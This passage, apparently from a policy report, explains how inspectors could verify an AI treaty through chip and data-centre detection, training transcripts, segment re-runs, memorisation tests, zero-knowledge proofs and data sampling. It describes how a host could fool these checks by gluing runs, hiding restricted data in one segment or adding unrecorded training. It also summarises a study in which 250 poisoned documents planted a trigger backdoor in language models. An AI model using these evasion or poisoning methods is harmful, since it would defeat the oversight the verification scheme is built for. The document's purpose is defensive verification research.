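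The best place to hide undeclared chips may be the host's declared data centre, since it already has a known reason to use power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting nuclear inspectors' checks of building layouts to look for hidden rooms in data centres.

### How well the sources work

Satellite imagery has the clearest performance figures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's classifier for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, so some of the missed sites were large enough for a prohibited run. The test was small and doesn't show how well the classifier would detect deliberately concealed sites.

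Large and small sites differ mostly in their cooling. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

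False alarms also create work for inspectors. If a classifier had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings for every million ordinary ones scanned.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, however, judges ordinary satellite images well suited to following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones can look generic. Clouds and indoor equipment make the task harder. Inspectors therefore shouldn't assume that the strong classifier result, though encouraging, would hold across a whole country.

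Images are also too imprecise to detect a small number of extra chips at a known site. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from visible cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had a published expected capacity of 300 MW. A thousand extra H100s would add less than half a percent to that capacity.

Thermal images can show whether a building is giving off heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas that it says reveals activity in near real time. But SatVu already knew where to look, so the image is not evidence that a thermal search would find an unknown site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that a host could release the heat elsewhere, perhaps by pumping it into a large body of water.

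Electricity records can reveal data centres inside ordinary-looking buildings, because data centres use power steadily day and night, whereas offices and shops use much less when closed. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An inspector also needs the electricity company's cooperation or a spy with access to its data.

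A host could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state could perhaps power even a large site secretly. More common generators, such as gas turbines, are easier to see. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus, although the Federation of American Scientists says permits covered only 15.

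Nobody seems to have measured how often procurement records or whistleblowers reveal undeclared chips. Investigators could look for unexplained purchases of chips, transformers or cooling equipment, but a host could buy through shell companies or use domestic suppliers. These methods probably work best against a state that has to import a lot of specialised equipment at once.

Whistleblowers can reveal an undeclared site that looks ordinary from the outside. Wasil and colleagues point to a US programme that pays people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers helped bring about a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch. Such cases show that insiders can expose well-hidden violations, but they can't be used to estimate how often insiders keep quiet.

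The chance that an insider exposes a site probably depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 50 insiders has a 64 percent chance of exposure that year, compared with 10 percent for a site with five. A host can threaten its staff or stop them from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

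### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Inspectors can combine these sources with Bayes' rule. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden site, which means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For each source that finds nothing, they multiply the odds by

P(no alarm | hidden site) / P(no alarm | no hidden site)

A source that would probably have raised an alarm if the site existed has a factor well below 1. A source that couldn't have detected the site, such as a sample from the host's own list, has a factor of 1.

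The table uses invented but plausible alarm rates for a year of searching. The rates for the larger site allow for some concealment, so its satellite rate is well below the classifier's perfect score.

| Source | Alarm rate with no hidden site | Alarm rate with 10,000 hidden H100s | Factor if no alarm | Alarm rate with 1,000 hidden H100s | Factor if no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | 60% | 0.44 | 12% | 0.98 |
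| Electricity records | 10% | 50% | 0.56 | 15% | 0.94 |
| Procurement records | 5% | 30% | 0.74 | 10% | 0.95 |
| Whistleblowers | 1% | 20% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.91 |

If the inspectors are looking for a site with 10,000 H100s and none of the sources raises an alarm, the odds become

0.25 × 0.44 × 0.56 × 0.74 × 0.81 ≈ 0.037

which is a probability of about 3.5 percent. Although each source is unreliable on its own, their combined silence is real evidence that the site doesn't exist. For a site with 1,000 H100s, the same silence lowers the probability only from 20 to 17 percent. The inspectors' conclusion then depends almost entirely on what they believed before they searched.

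The rule also works for alarms. If satellite images and electricity records both raise an alarm about the larger site and the other two sources don't, the probability rises to about 82 percent. This would be a strong reason to request an inspection, but an accusation based on this evidence would be wrong nearly one time in five.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the sources fail independently, which is often untrue. A host that puts its chips underground and generates its own electricity may hide them from both satellite images and electricity records. In the table, the chance that both sources miss the larger site is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent if they fail independently, but 40 percent if electricity records miss every site that satellites miss. In the second case, the probability of a hidden site after a year without detections is about 7 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

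Repeated searches have the same problem. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If satellites photograph a construction site every month for two years and each image has an independent 10 percent chance of revealing the site's purpose, the chance of discovery is 92 percent. But if a host installs its chips in an existing warehouse, none of the 24 images may reveal them.

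## Showing that the declared training data were the data used

The hypothetical state declared that it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of text without restricted biology data. But it could have trained the model on other text and assembled 15 trillion clean tokens afterwards to give the inspector. A random sample of those tokens would contain no restricted data whether or not the model was trained on them, so the sample is no evidence about the model until the inspector knows that these tokens were the training data.

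Examining the finished model isn't enough to establish which data were used to train it, because the model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that contain no list of the training documents. Questioning the model is also unreliable, because a developer can train it not to reveal what was in its training data.

The evidence has to come from the training run, so the host keeps a training transcript. It contains the data in the order of use, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals anyway. The inspector then has to find out whether the transcript is genuine. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. They define a valid procedure as one that, with high probability, accepts an honest host's transcript and rejects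 any transcript a host could feasibly compute that names a different data set. Their paper offers a set of practical tests, but it doesn't claim that they meet this definition or prove that no host can get past them.

Suppose the state's model has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would finish it in three weeks.

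### Fixing the data and their order

The host first commits to the data, which contain 15 billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. It calculates a fingerprint of each document with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It then calculates a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, then of each pair of those, and so on until one is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the last fingerprint, its root, is typically 32 bytes long. Before training starts, the host gives the inspector the root and the number of documents.

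If the inspector later draws document number 4,821,350,007, the host supplies the document and the 34 neighbouring fingerprints on its path to the root. The inspector recalculates the path, and the result won't match the root if the host has changed even a single comma. The 34 fingerprints take up about a kilobyte, and the host doesn't have to reveal any other document.

A commitment shows that the clean data set existed before the run, but the host could still have trained on something else. It would then need a false transcript showing that the clean data produced the real model. If the host may choose the starting weights, it can easily forge one by declaring the finished weights as the "random" starting values and claiming that training barely changed them. It can also design documents, or arrange existing ones, so that each update pushes the weights towards the model it actually trained.

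Choi and colleagues prevent both tricks by taking these choices away from the host. A random seed is a number from which a program generates a long series of random-looking numbers. They calculate the seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins two strings of digits, and r is a 32-bit number that the host chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Editing even one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the documents. The host therefore can't tailor a document to the state the model will be in when it trains on that document.

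The host can still try about 4 billion values of r. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this won't help. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2567 equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them, so the chance of ending near one particular set of weights is negligible. The argument assumes that the arrangements are far apart. It fails for very simple models, such as linear ones, where every run ends with about the same weights.

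### Re-running parts of the run

The inspector still has to check that training on the committed data leads from each checkpoint to the next. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so a government that did this for every developer would need as much as all of them combined.

Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model, checks a training run by repeating only parts of it. The inspector selects some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first of each pair, trains on the documents the transcript lists for the segment between them, and compares the result with the second. The two never match exactly on ordinary hardware, so the inspector needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the re-run weights and the stored weights by the distance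 the weights moved during the segment. If a segment moved the weights by 10 units and the re-run ends 0.2 units from the stored checkpoint, the error is 2 percent. If the segment was reported honestly, the error should nearly always be within the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues checked the segments of training in which the weights had changed most, but Shavit notes that later papers showed how to evade their method. If the inspector chooses segments at random instead, the host can't predict which ones will be checked.

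Suppose the host saves 10,000 checkpoints, so that each segment covers 1.5 billion tokens, and 100 segments are false. The calculation is the same as for missing chips. If the inspector re-runs 300 randomly chosen segments, the chance of missing all the false ones is

(1 − 300/10,000)^100 ≈ 5 percent

If only one segment is false, the chance of missing it is 1 − 300/10,000, or 97 percent.

Re-running 300 segments takes only 3 percent of the original computing. That is 15,000 H100-hours, or about six days on 100 H100s. Each checkpoint is 120 gigabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimiser's records, so all 10,000 would fit on about 50 large hard drives. But checkpoints of the largest models can be terabytes each.

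The 97 percent is the more serious problem. At 10,000 tokens per scientific article, one segment can hold 150,000 articles. A host that wants to train its model on virology can put all the virology material into a single segment, and an inspector would have to re-run 9,500 segments to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. So the inspector needs a second test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment.

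### Testing what the model has just memorised

Choi and colleagues found one in the way models learn. A model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the text. Shortly after training on a document, a model predicts it a little better than similar text it has never encountered, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage as

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

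The held-out documents are the last ones in the random order, and the host must not train on them. If the transcript is true, memorisation of a segment's documents should jump between the checkpoints before and after that segment.

They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, in 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models whose developer released the exact order of the training data, at sizes of 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On average, memorisation of each segment peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on modern ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when the updates to the model become smaller.

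To test the order of the data, the inspector samples the documents listed for a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole data set. If the listed order is false, about half will. In that case, the probability that 600 or more out of 1,000 would do so by chance is less than one in a billion.

A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much of a segment the host could have skipped. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them will have jumps below the 10th percentile of held-out jumps. If 2 percent of all documents in the segment have jumps that small, then at most 0.02/0.10 = 20 percent of the segment can have been skipped.

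These tests need a sample of only about 1 percent of the documents in each segment, and measuring the loss on a document takes a third of the computation of training on it. The inspector measures four such samples per segment, so the total is 4 × 1/3 × 1 percent, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original run.

### Attacks on the tests

Choi and colleagues then built false transcripts to see which ones the tests would detect. A gluing attack joins the beginning of one run to the end of another and leaves out the second run's early data. The weights jump abruptly at the join, and the checkpoints after it show no memorisation of the segments before it. A host can hide the jump by inserting checkpoints that are averages of the two runs, but these fail the memorisation test because they were not trained on the listed documents.

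Adding undeclared data is harder to detect, because the inspector can't measure memorisation of documents it doesn't have. In the experiments, one segment received either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent extra data (about 25 million tokens) consisting of program code from GitHub. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights moved visibly further in that segment than in its neighbours, and a re-run of the segment ended well away from the stored checkpoint.

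The host can suppress the extra movement by leaving out one declared document for each undeclared one it adds. It then has to pass the test for skipped documents, which reliably distinguished complete segments from those with 5 percent missing. The host could instead add a little undeclared data to every segment so that none stands out, so the procedure re-runs some randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones.

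Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests miss modest additions to a few segments. Suppose the state replaces 1 percent of a single segment with restricted text, a fifth of the share that the experiments tested. That would add 15 million tokens, or 1,500 articles. Random re-runs would miss the segment 97 percent of the time, and the weights might not change enough during it to attract attention. The tests also can't detect a small direct change to the weights, which is enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour. A host might be able to disguise larger additions by secretly training more gently than it reported, so that the weights change less. Combinations of these methods are largely unexplored, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists data and code designed to fool partial re-runs among the unsolved problems.

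The tests are therefore much better at detecting that the whole data set was replaced than that a small, targeted set was added. A host that trained on a completely different data set would have to fake thousands of segments. The tests are poorly suited to the biology clause, since the host might want to hide only a few thousand articles.

### Linking a chip to a transcript

A genuine transcript doesn't show that the host trained no other model. The state could keep perfect records of a clean run and say nothing about a second one. Shavit's design addresses this with the fingerprints that firmware takes at random moments on each chip. (How many chips the inspector has to examine is a matter of the sampling formula for chips.)

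A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, called a shard, with millions or billions of values. The firmware logs a fingerprint of the shard and sends a full copy to the host's own storage. When the inspector finds the fingerprint on a sampled chip, the check proceeds as follows:

1. The host produces the stored shard, and the inspector confirms that its fingerprint matches the logged one.
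2. The host names the transcript and the training step that the shard came from.
3. The two sides load the last checkpoint before that step, re-run the training from there, and compare the relevant piece of the result with the shard.

The comparison in the third step can allow for small numerical differences, because only the log and the stored copy have to match exactly. There are so many possible shards that a clean transcript won't produce the right values by accident. If the host trained a second model, the host needs a second transcript that lists the data used.

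The chip can also log a fingerprint of the host's commitment to the data and settings. This proves that the host made the commitment before the firmware took later snapshots on that chip, and so before anyone knew which weights those snapshots would contain. It also helps the inspector that the host must commit without knowing all the tests. Shavit suggests keeping some of them secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

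The host has to keep a transcript of every run on the monitored chips, including small ones, since a single shard doesn't reveal how long the run it came from was. A host might split one long run into many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can recalculate from a short seed.

Giving the inspector the files directly would expose the host's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have vetted. The host first hands over only fingerprints of the transcript. It later loads the real files into the cluster, where a program checks them against the fingerprints, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. No one has yet found a version of this check that is both efficient and provably hard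 to fool.

### Making re-runs exact

A re-run of the training must tolerate small differences from the original results, which gives a dishonest host some room to cheat. These differences arise because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip model, the software and sometimes timing. The tiny differences build up from one training update to the next.

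*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to make a re-run of training match the original. The Verde system includes a library that fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of chips produce identical results. A second method trains in higher precision, rounds after intermediate steps and logs certain rounding decisions for the re-run to follow. Both methods constrain how the host trains the model, which is likely to slow training somewhat.

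If re-running the computation gives exactly the same results, two parties who disagree can also find the error quickly. They compare fingerprints of their results halfway through the computation. If these match, the error is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. Repeating this 20 times, each time on the half with the error, narrows a million steps down to one, and a referee needs to recalculate only that step. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar method for inspectors who don't have the computing power to re-run a whole segment. The host re-runs the segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and the inspector picks a shorter piece to check.

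### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the data or the weights. Its security rests on mathematics, so the inspector needs neither a copy of the files nor a trusted cluster. Of the systems in the survey by Allen and colleagues, ZkAudit is the closest to what a treaty would need. The host commits to its data set and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later ask the host to run any agreed program on the committed data, such as a search for restricted biology, and to prove that the answer is correct.

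The obstacle is the computing time that a proof takes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, cites a system called zkLLM that proved one pass of 2,048 tokens through a trained model with 13 billion parameters. The proof took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100. Running the pass itself on the same chip takes about a third of a second at half the chip's rated speed, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

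A segment of 1.5 billion tokens has about 730,000 such passes, and proving them would take one A100 almost 19 years. Proving this one segment out of 10,000 would take a tenth as much computing as the state's entire training run. The proof would also cover only the forward part of training, in which the model makes its predictions, and not the larger part that calculates the updates.

Proofs of complete training steps exist for much smaller models. In its developers' 2024 tests, Kaizen, one of the systems in the survey, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, it would take about half a year to prove a run of 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 experiment. Allen and colleagues conclude that methods for verifying training fall far short of what the most advanced models would require.

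### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what it ran. An enclave could calculate each document's fingerprint while reading it, train on the documents, and sign the final weights together with the root of the hash tree. This would cover every training step instead of a sample. It would add little computation because the chip runs ordinary training code, and it wouldn't become much harder as the model grows.

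Enclaves require both sides to trust the chipmaker and to believe that the host can't break into its own hardware. Allen and colleagues consider enclaves suitable only where that trust exists, and Shavit expects a host with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat them. Cankaya thinks rival states should not rely on any chip that both would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Enclaves therefore suit a regulator checking a domestic company better than the United States and China checking each other.

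### Network taps and a sealed facility

In Cankaya's scheme, a tap on each cable into a group of servers calculates fingerprints of all the traffic and sends them to the inspector, while the host keeps the traffic. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random. The host must then produce the matching traffic and a description of the work it belonged to, inside a sealed room in the host's own building.

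The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each repeats the computation, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The host and the inspector don't need to trust the same processor, but they do need to inspect the glass fibres and splitters that carry the signals, and to use guards, cameras and sensors to make sure nothing bypasses the taps.

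The system would work with existing chips, and Cankaya aims to keep its cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent. No one has built the complete system. Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data. Either the taps have to surround the whole cluster, or engineers have to find a way to sample its fastest internal links. Cankaya has so far used exact recalculation to reproduce the output of a finished model with 4 billion parameters.

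Taps are well suited to checking training data because undeclared text has to get into the cluster somehow. But the host could store it on the servers before the taps are installed. To prevent this, the inspector can have the machines fill their memory and drives with random data and then ask for the contents of random positions. Wiping the memory this way takes tens of minutes, and wiping the drives takes hours.

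Even a slow leak past the taps could bring in a significant amount of training data. Cankaya thinks secret channels, such as radio or signals on the power line, can realistically be kept below some kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, a host could bring in 225 megabytes during a three-week run, which is about 56 million tokens of plain text, or 5,600 scientific articles.

| Method | Extra computing | What the two sides must trust | Models in published tests |
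|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | About 3 percent for 300 of 10,000 segments | A shared cluster, and a tolerance for numerical differences | 124 million parameters (training); 1 billion for the memorisation test |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | More than 2,000 times the original computation | The mathematics | 10 million (training); 13 billion (use of a finished model) |
| Secure enclaves | Little | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to its owner | Size is not the main limit |
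| Network taps | Depends on how much the sealed room recalculates | Simple optical parts and physical security | 4 billion (use of a finished model) |

Re-running segments looks like the most practical method for a treaty in the near future. It already works for training, and the share of the run's computation it requires doesn't rise with the size of the model. But it was tested on a model with 124 million parameters, far fewer than the state's 10 billion and fewer still than the largest models have. Governments would want to see it work on a large commercial run before they relied on it.

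### Training that the transcript leaves out

A host state can follow every rule during the declared run and train the model further afterwards. It finishes a model trained only on the declared data, hands over a genuine transcript, and then trains a copy on 1.5 billion tokens of restricted text. The extra training takes about 50 H100-hours, or just over three hours on the 16 H100s that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Even on monitored chips, firmware that takes a snapshot every ten days would probably miss it.

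The inspector can catch this only by examining the model in use. If its weights differ from the last checkpoint in the transcript, someone has changed them. One of Cankaya's examples of a possible treaty rule would allow hosts to run only approved models, and the inspector could use the taps and the sealed room to check compliance. The inspector would still miss a copy on hardware outside the monitored sites.

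Developers often start training from an earlier model instead of from random weights, which is a problem for verification even when the host is honest. A treaty could allow this if the first checkpoint of the new transcript is the last checkpoint of an older transcript that inspectors have already verified. But many companies build on models that others have released for free download, and those usually come without a transcript. The declaration "no restricted biology data" would then cover only the later training.

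An earlier model can also influence a new one through its training data. The state could train a secret model on restricted biology, have it write textbooks, and declare these as part of the clean data set. The transcript would be true, so the inspector would notice only by reading the right documents and recognising what they contained. This is a problem of estimating the data set's composition.

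The largest gap in these methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason, write software and operate tools. The training data are the model's own attempts, so they don't yet exist when the host would have to commit to them. Choi and colleagues state that their procedure doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to cover it.

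The proposed solution for data that arrive in batches is for the host to commit to each batch before training on it and derive a new seed. This works as long as each batch is too large for the host to find a convenient order by trial and error. With reinforcement learning, it would fix the attempts and their order, but it would not show that the model wrote them. The host could insert pages from a virology manual and record them as the model's answers.

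A treaty could partly solve this by requiring the host to commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the random numbers used to select the model's words. The inspector could then load a checkpoint, repeat a sample of the attempts and compare the answers. If 1,000 of a million recorded answers are forgeries, repeating 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one, if the re-runs are exact. If they aren't, a re-run may produce a different word early on and therefore a different answer, even though the host was honest.

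When the model uses outside tools, the inspector also needs a record of what the tools returned. A web page may have changed since the run, or the host may control the site and may have used it to feed restricted text to the model. Network taps would record the pages as they arrived.

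## Estimating what the training data contain from a sample

Once the inspector knows which data set produced the model, they still have to find out what is in it. A treaty could ban a kind of text outright, as the hypothetical state's biology clause does. It could also cap a category's share of the data or require a minimum share, for example of examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Even a ban needs some tolerance. Billions of web pages will almost certainly include a few restricted ones by accident, so a limit of zero would make nearly every honest host a violator.

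Such rules are only worth verifying if leaving text out changes what a model can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out documents related to biological threats. They then gave the models a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones 34 to 37 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In a harder format, where the model can't compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered ones 24 to 27 percent, no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed scores on general knowledge.

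The effect of filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a rule on the composition of training data would do little to limit a model that can search the web. The models were also small, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

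### Documents, tokens or training steps

The parties have to agree on a unit, such as documents or tokens, before they can agree on a share of the training data. In the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used a mixture in which academic papers made up 35 percent of the documents but only 23 percent of the tokens. This mixture would have exceeded a 30 percent cap on academic text if the share were measured in documents, but not if it were measured in tokens.

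Repetition also matters, because developers often train on valuable text several times. Suppose 0.1 percent of a host's documents are restricted articles of 10,000 tokens each, and the other documents average 1,000 tokens. The host trains on the restricted articles four times and on everything else once.

| Unit | Restricted share |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0.1% |
| Tokens in the data set | 1.0% |
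| Tokens processed during training | 3.8% |

Counting the training steps that include a restricted article gives yet another result. In each step, the developer updates the model on one batch of text, which was about 4 million tokens in the filtering experiments. Nearly every batch will contain a restricted article if the host shuffles its data, but only about 4 percent will if it keeps those articles together.

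For a rule about knowledge, tokens processed are probably the best unit, since they reflect both length and repetition. They are also easy to sample, because the inspector can pick random token positions in the training transcript and read the document at each one. A document's chance of being drawn is then proportional to its length and to the number of times the host used it. The share of draws that land on restricted text estimates that text's share of all tokens processed, just as drawing chips by capacity estimates missing capacity. The host's commitment has to cover each document's length as well as its text, or the host could shift the positions after the draw.

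### Rare documents

Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, two thirds the size of the hypothetical state's, in 10 billion documents of equal length that the host used once each. An inspector reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing restricted. The highest restricted share p that is still consistent with this result, at the 95 percent confidence level, solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if a sample of n contains no hits, the upper limit is about 3/n. Here the limit still allows 10 million documents, or 10 billion tokens.

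O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their filtering by training the models twice on biology papers totaling about 150 million tokens. If the corpus held 65 times that much biology text, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of it one time in 20. If it held 15 times as much, the sample would contain none of it about half the time.

The inspector would have to read about 197,000 documents without a hit to bring the upper limit down to a single collection. At three minutes each, this would take one person nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of work, which a treaty organisation could fund.

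Planting a specific behaviour takes far less text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

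To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of 250 documents from 10 billion, an inspector needs

10,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 119 million

draws. Reading them would take one person about 3,000 years.

The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough among 10 trillion. Packing many poisoned documents into each batch also made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Producing gibberish is much easier to learn than virology. If 300 million tokens of papers couldn't undo the filtering, a few hundred documents are unlikely to teach a model much biology. A sample of realistic size can therefore give useful evidence about whether the training data contain a body of knowledge, but not about whether they contain a planted behaviour.

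Since only software could check 119 million documents, it may as well check all 10 billion. O'Brien and colleagues checked 410 million documents in two stages. A program first searched for 6,178 technical terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified the rest. Building and running this filter took less than 1 percent of the operations needed to train the main model. Filtering took 80 H100s a day and a half. At that rate, 100 H100s would need about three weeks to filter 10 trillion tokens.

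Scanning every document eliminates sampling error, but the software can still misclassify documents. In tests, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. It flagged 8.4 percent of the real corpus. At that rate, it would flag 840 million documents out of 10 billion. If 250 of the 10 billion were restricted and the list flagged 245 of them, an inspector would have to read about 10 million flagged documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A list of biology terms also wouldn't help find poisoned documents about other subjects.

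### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of restricted documents that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of unrestricted documents that it passes. If the true restricted share is π, the classifier flags a share

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

With a sensitivity of 95 percent, a specificity of 99 percent and a true share of 0.1 percent, p is 1.09 percent. An inspector who took p as the true share would overstate the violation elevenfold, because false alarms outnumber real finds by more than ten to one.

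Solving the equation for π gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here it gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1)/0.94 ≈ 0.1 percent, as it should. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance as

Var(π) = [p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

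where n is the number of documents scanned, and m and r are the numbers of restricted and unrestricted documents that experts used to measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

If the software scans the whole corpus, the first term practically disappears. The second is tiny because π is small. But with r = 10,000, the third alone gives a margin of error of 0.21 percentage points, twice the share that the inspector is trying to measure. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of this. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3 percent of a group of pregnant women, which the correction reduced to 2.4 percent. The standard error was 3.7 points, largely because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

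The formula can also give a negative answer. If the classifier flags 0.9 percent of the corpus but its estimated false alarm rate is 1 percent, the formula gives −0.1 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. An inspector should also ask whether the documents used to test the classifier resembled the corpus, since the correction assumes the same error rates in both.

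An alternative is prediction-powered inference. The inspector takes the share that the classifier flags, has experts read a random sample, and subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version gives the classifier only as much weight as it deserves. With a full scan and 10,000 random documents read by experts, their formulas give these margins for the example:

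| Method | Margin of error (95 percent), percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.21 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.20 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.06 |
| Reading alone, without the classifier | 0.06 |

For a category this rare, the classifier is much more useful for choosing which documents the experts read than for improving an estimate from a random sample, where it adds almost nothing. Suppose the experts read 5,000 flagged documents and 5,000 unflagged ones. About 8.7 percent of the flagged documents will be restricted, so flagged restricted documents make up 0.095 percent of the corpus, give or take 0.009. The experts will most likely find no restricted documents among the unflagged ones, so by the rule of three those add at most 0.06 percent. The total is then between about 0.09 and 0.16 percent, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about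 how many restricted documents the classifier misses. This approach also doesn't depend on error rates measured on other documents.

### Sources, near-copies and disguised text

The inspector can also divide the corpus by source, just as chips can be divided by model. If 100 million of the 10 billion documents are academic papers, a random sample of 3,000 documents from the whole corpus will include about 30 papers. If the inspector instead samples 3,000 of the papers and finds none restricted, that would show that at most 100,000 papers are restricted. The host could hide virology papers by labeling them as web pages, so the inspector should sort the documents with its own software and still sample the other sources.

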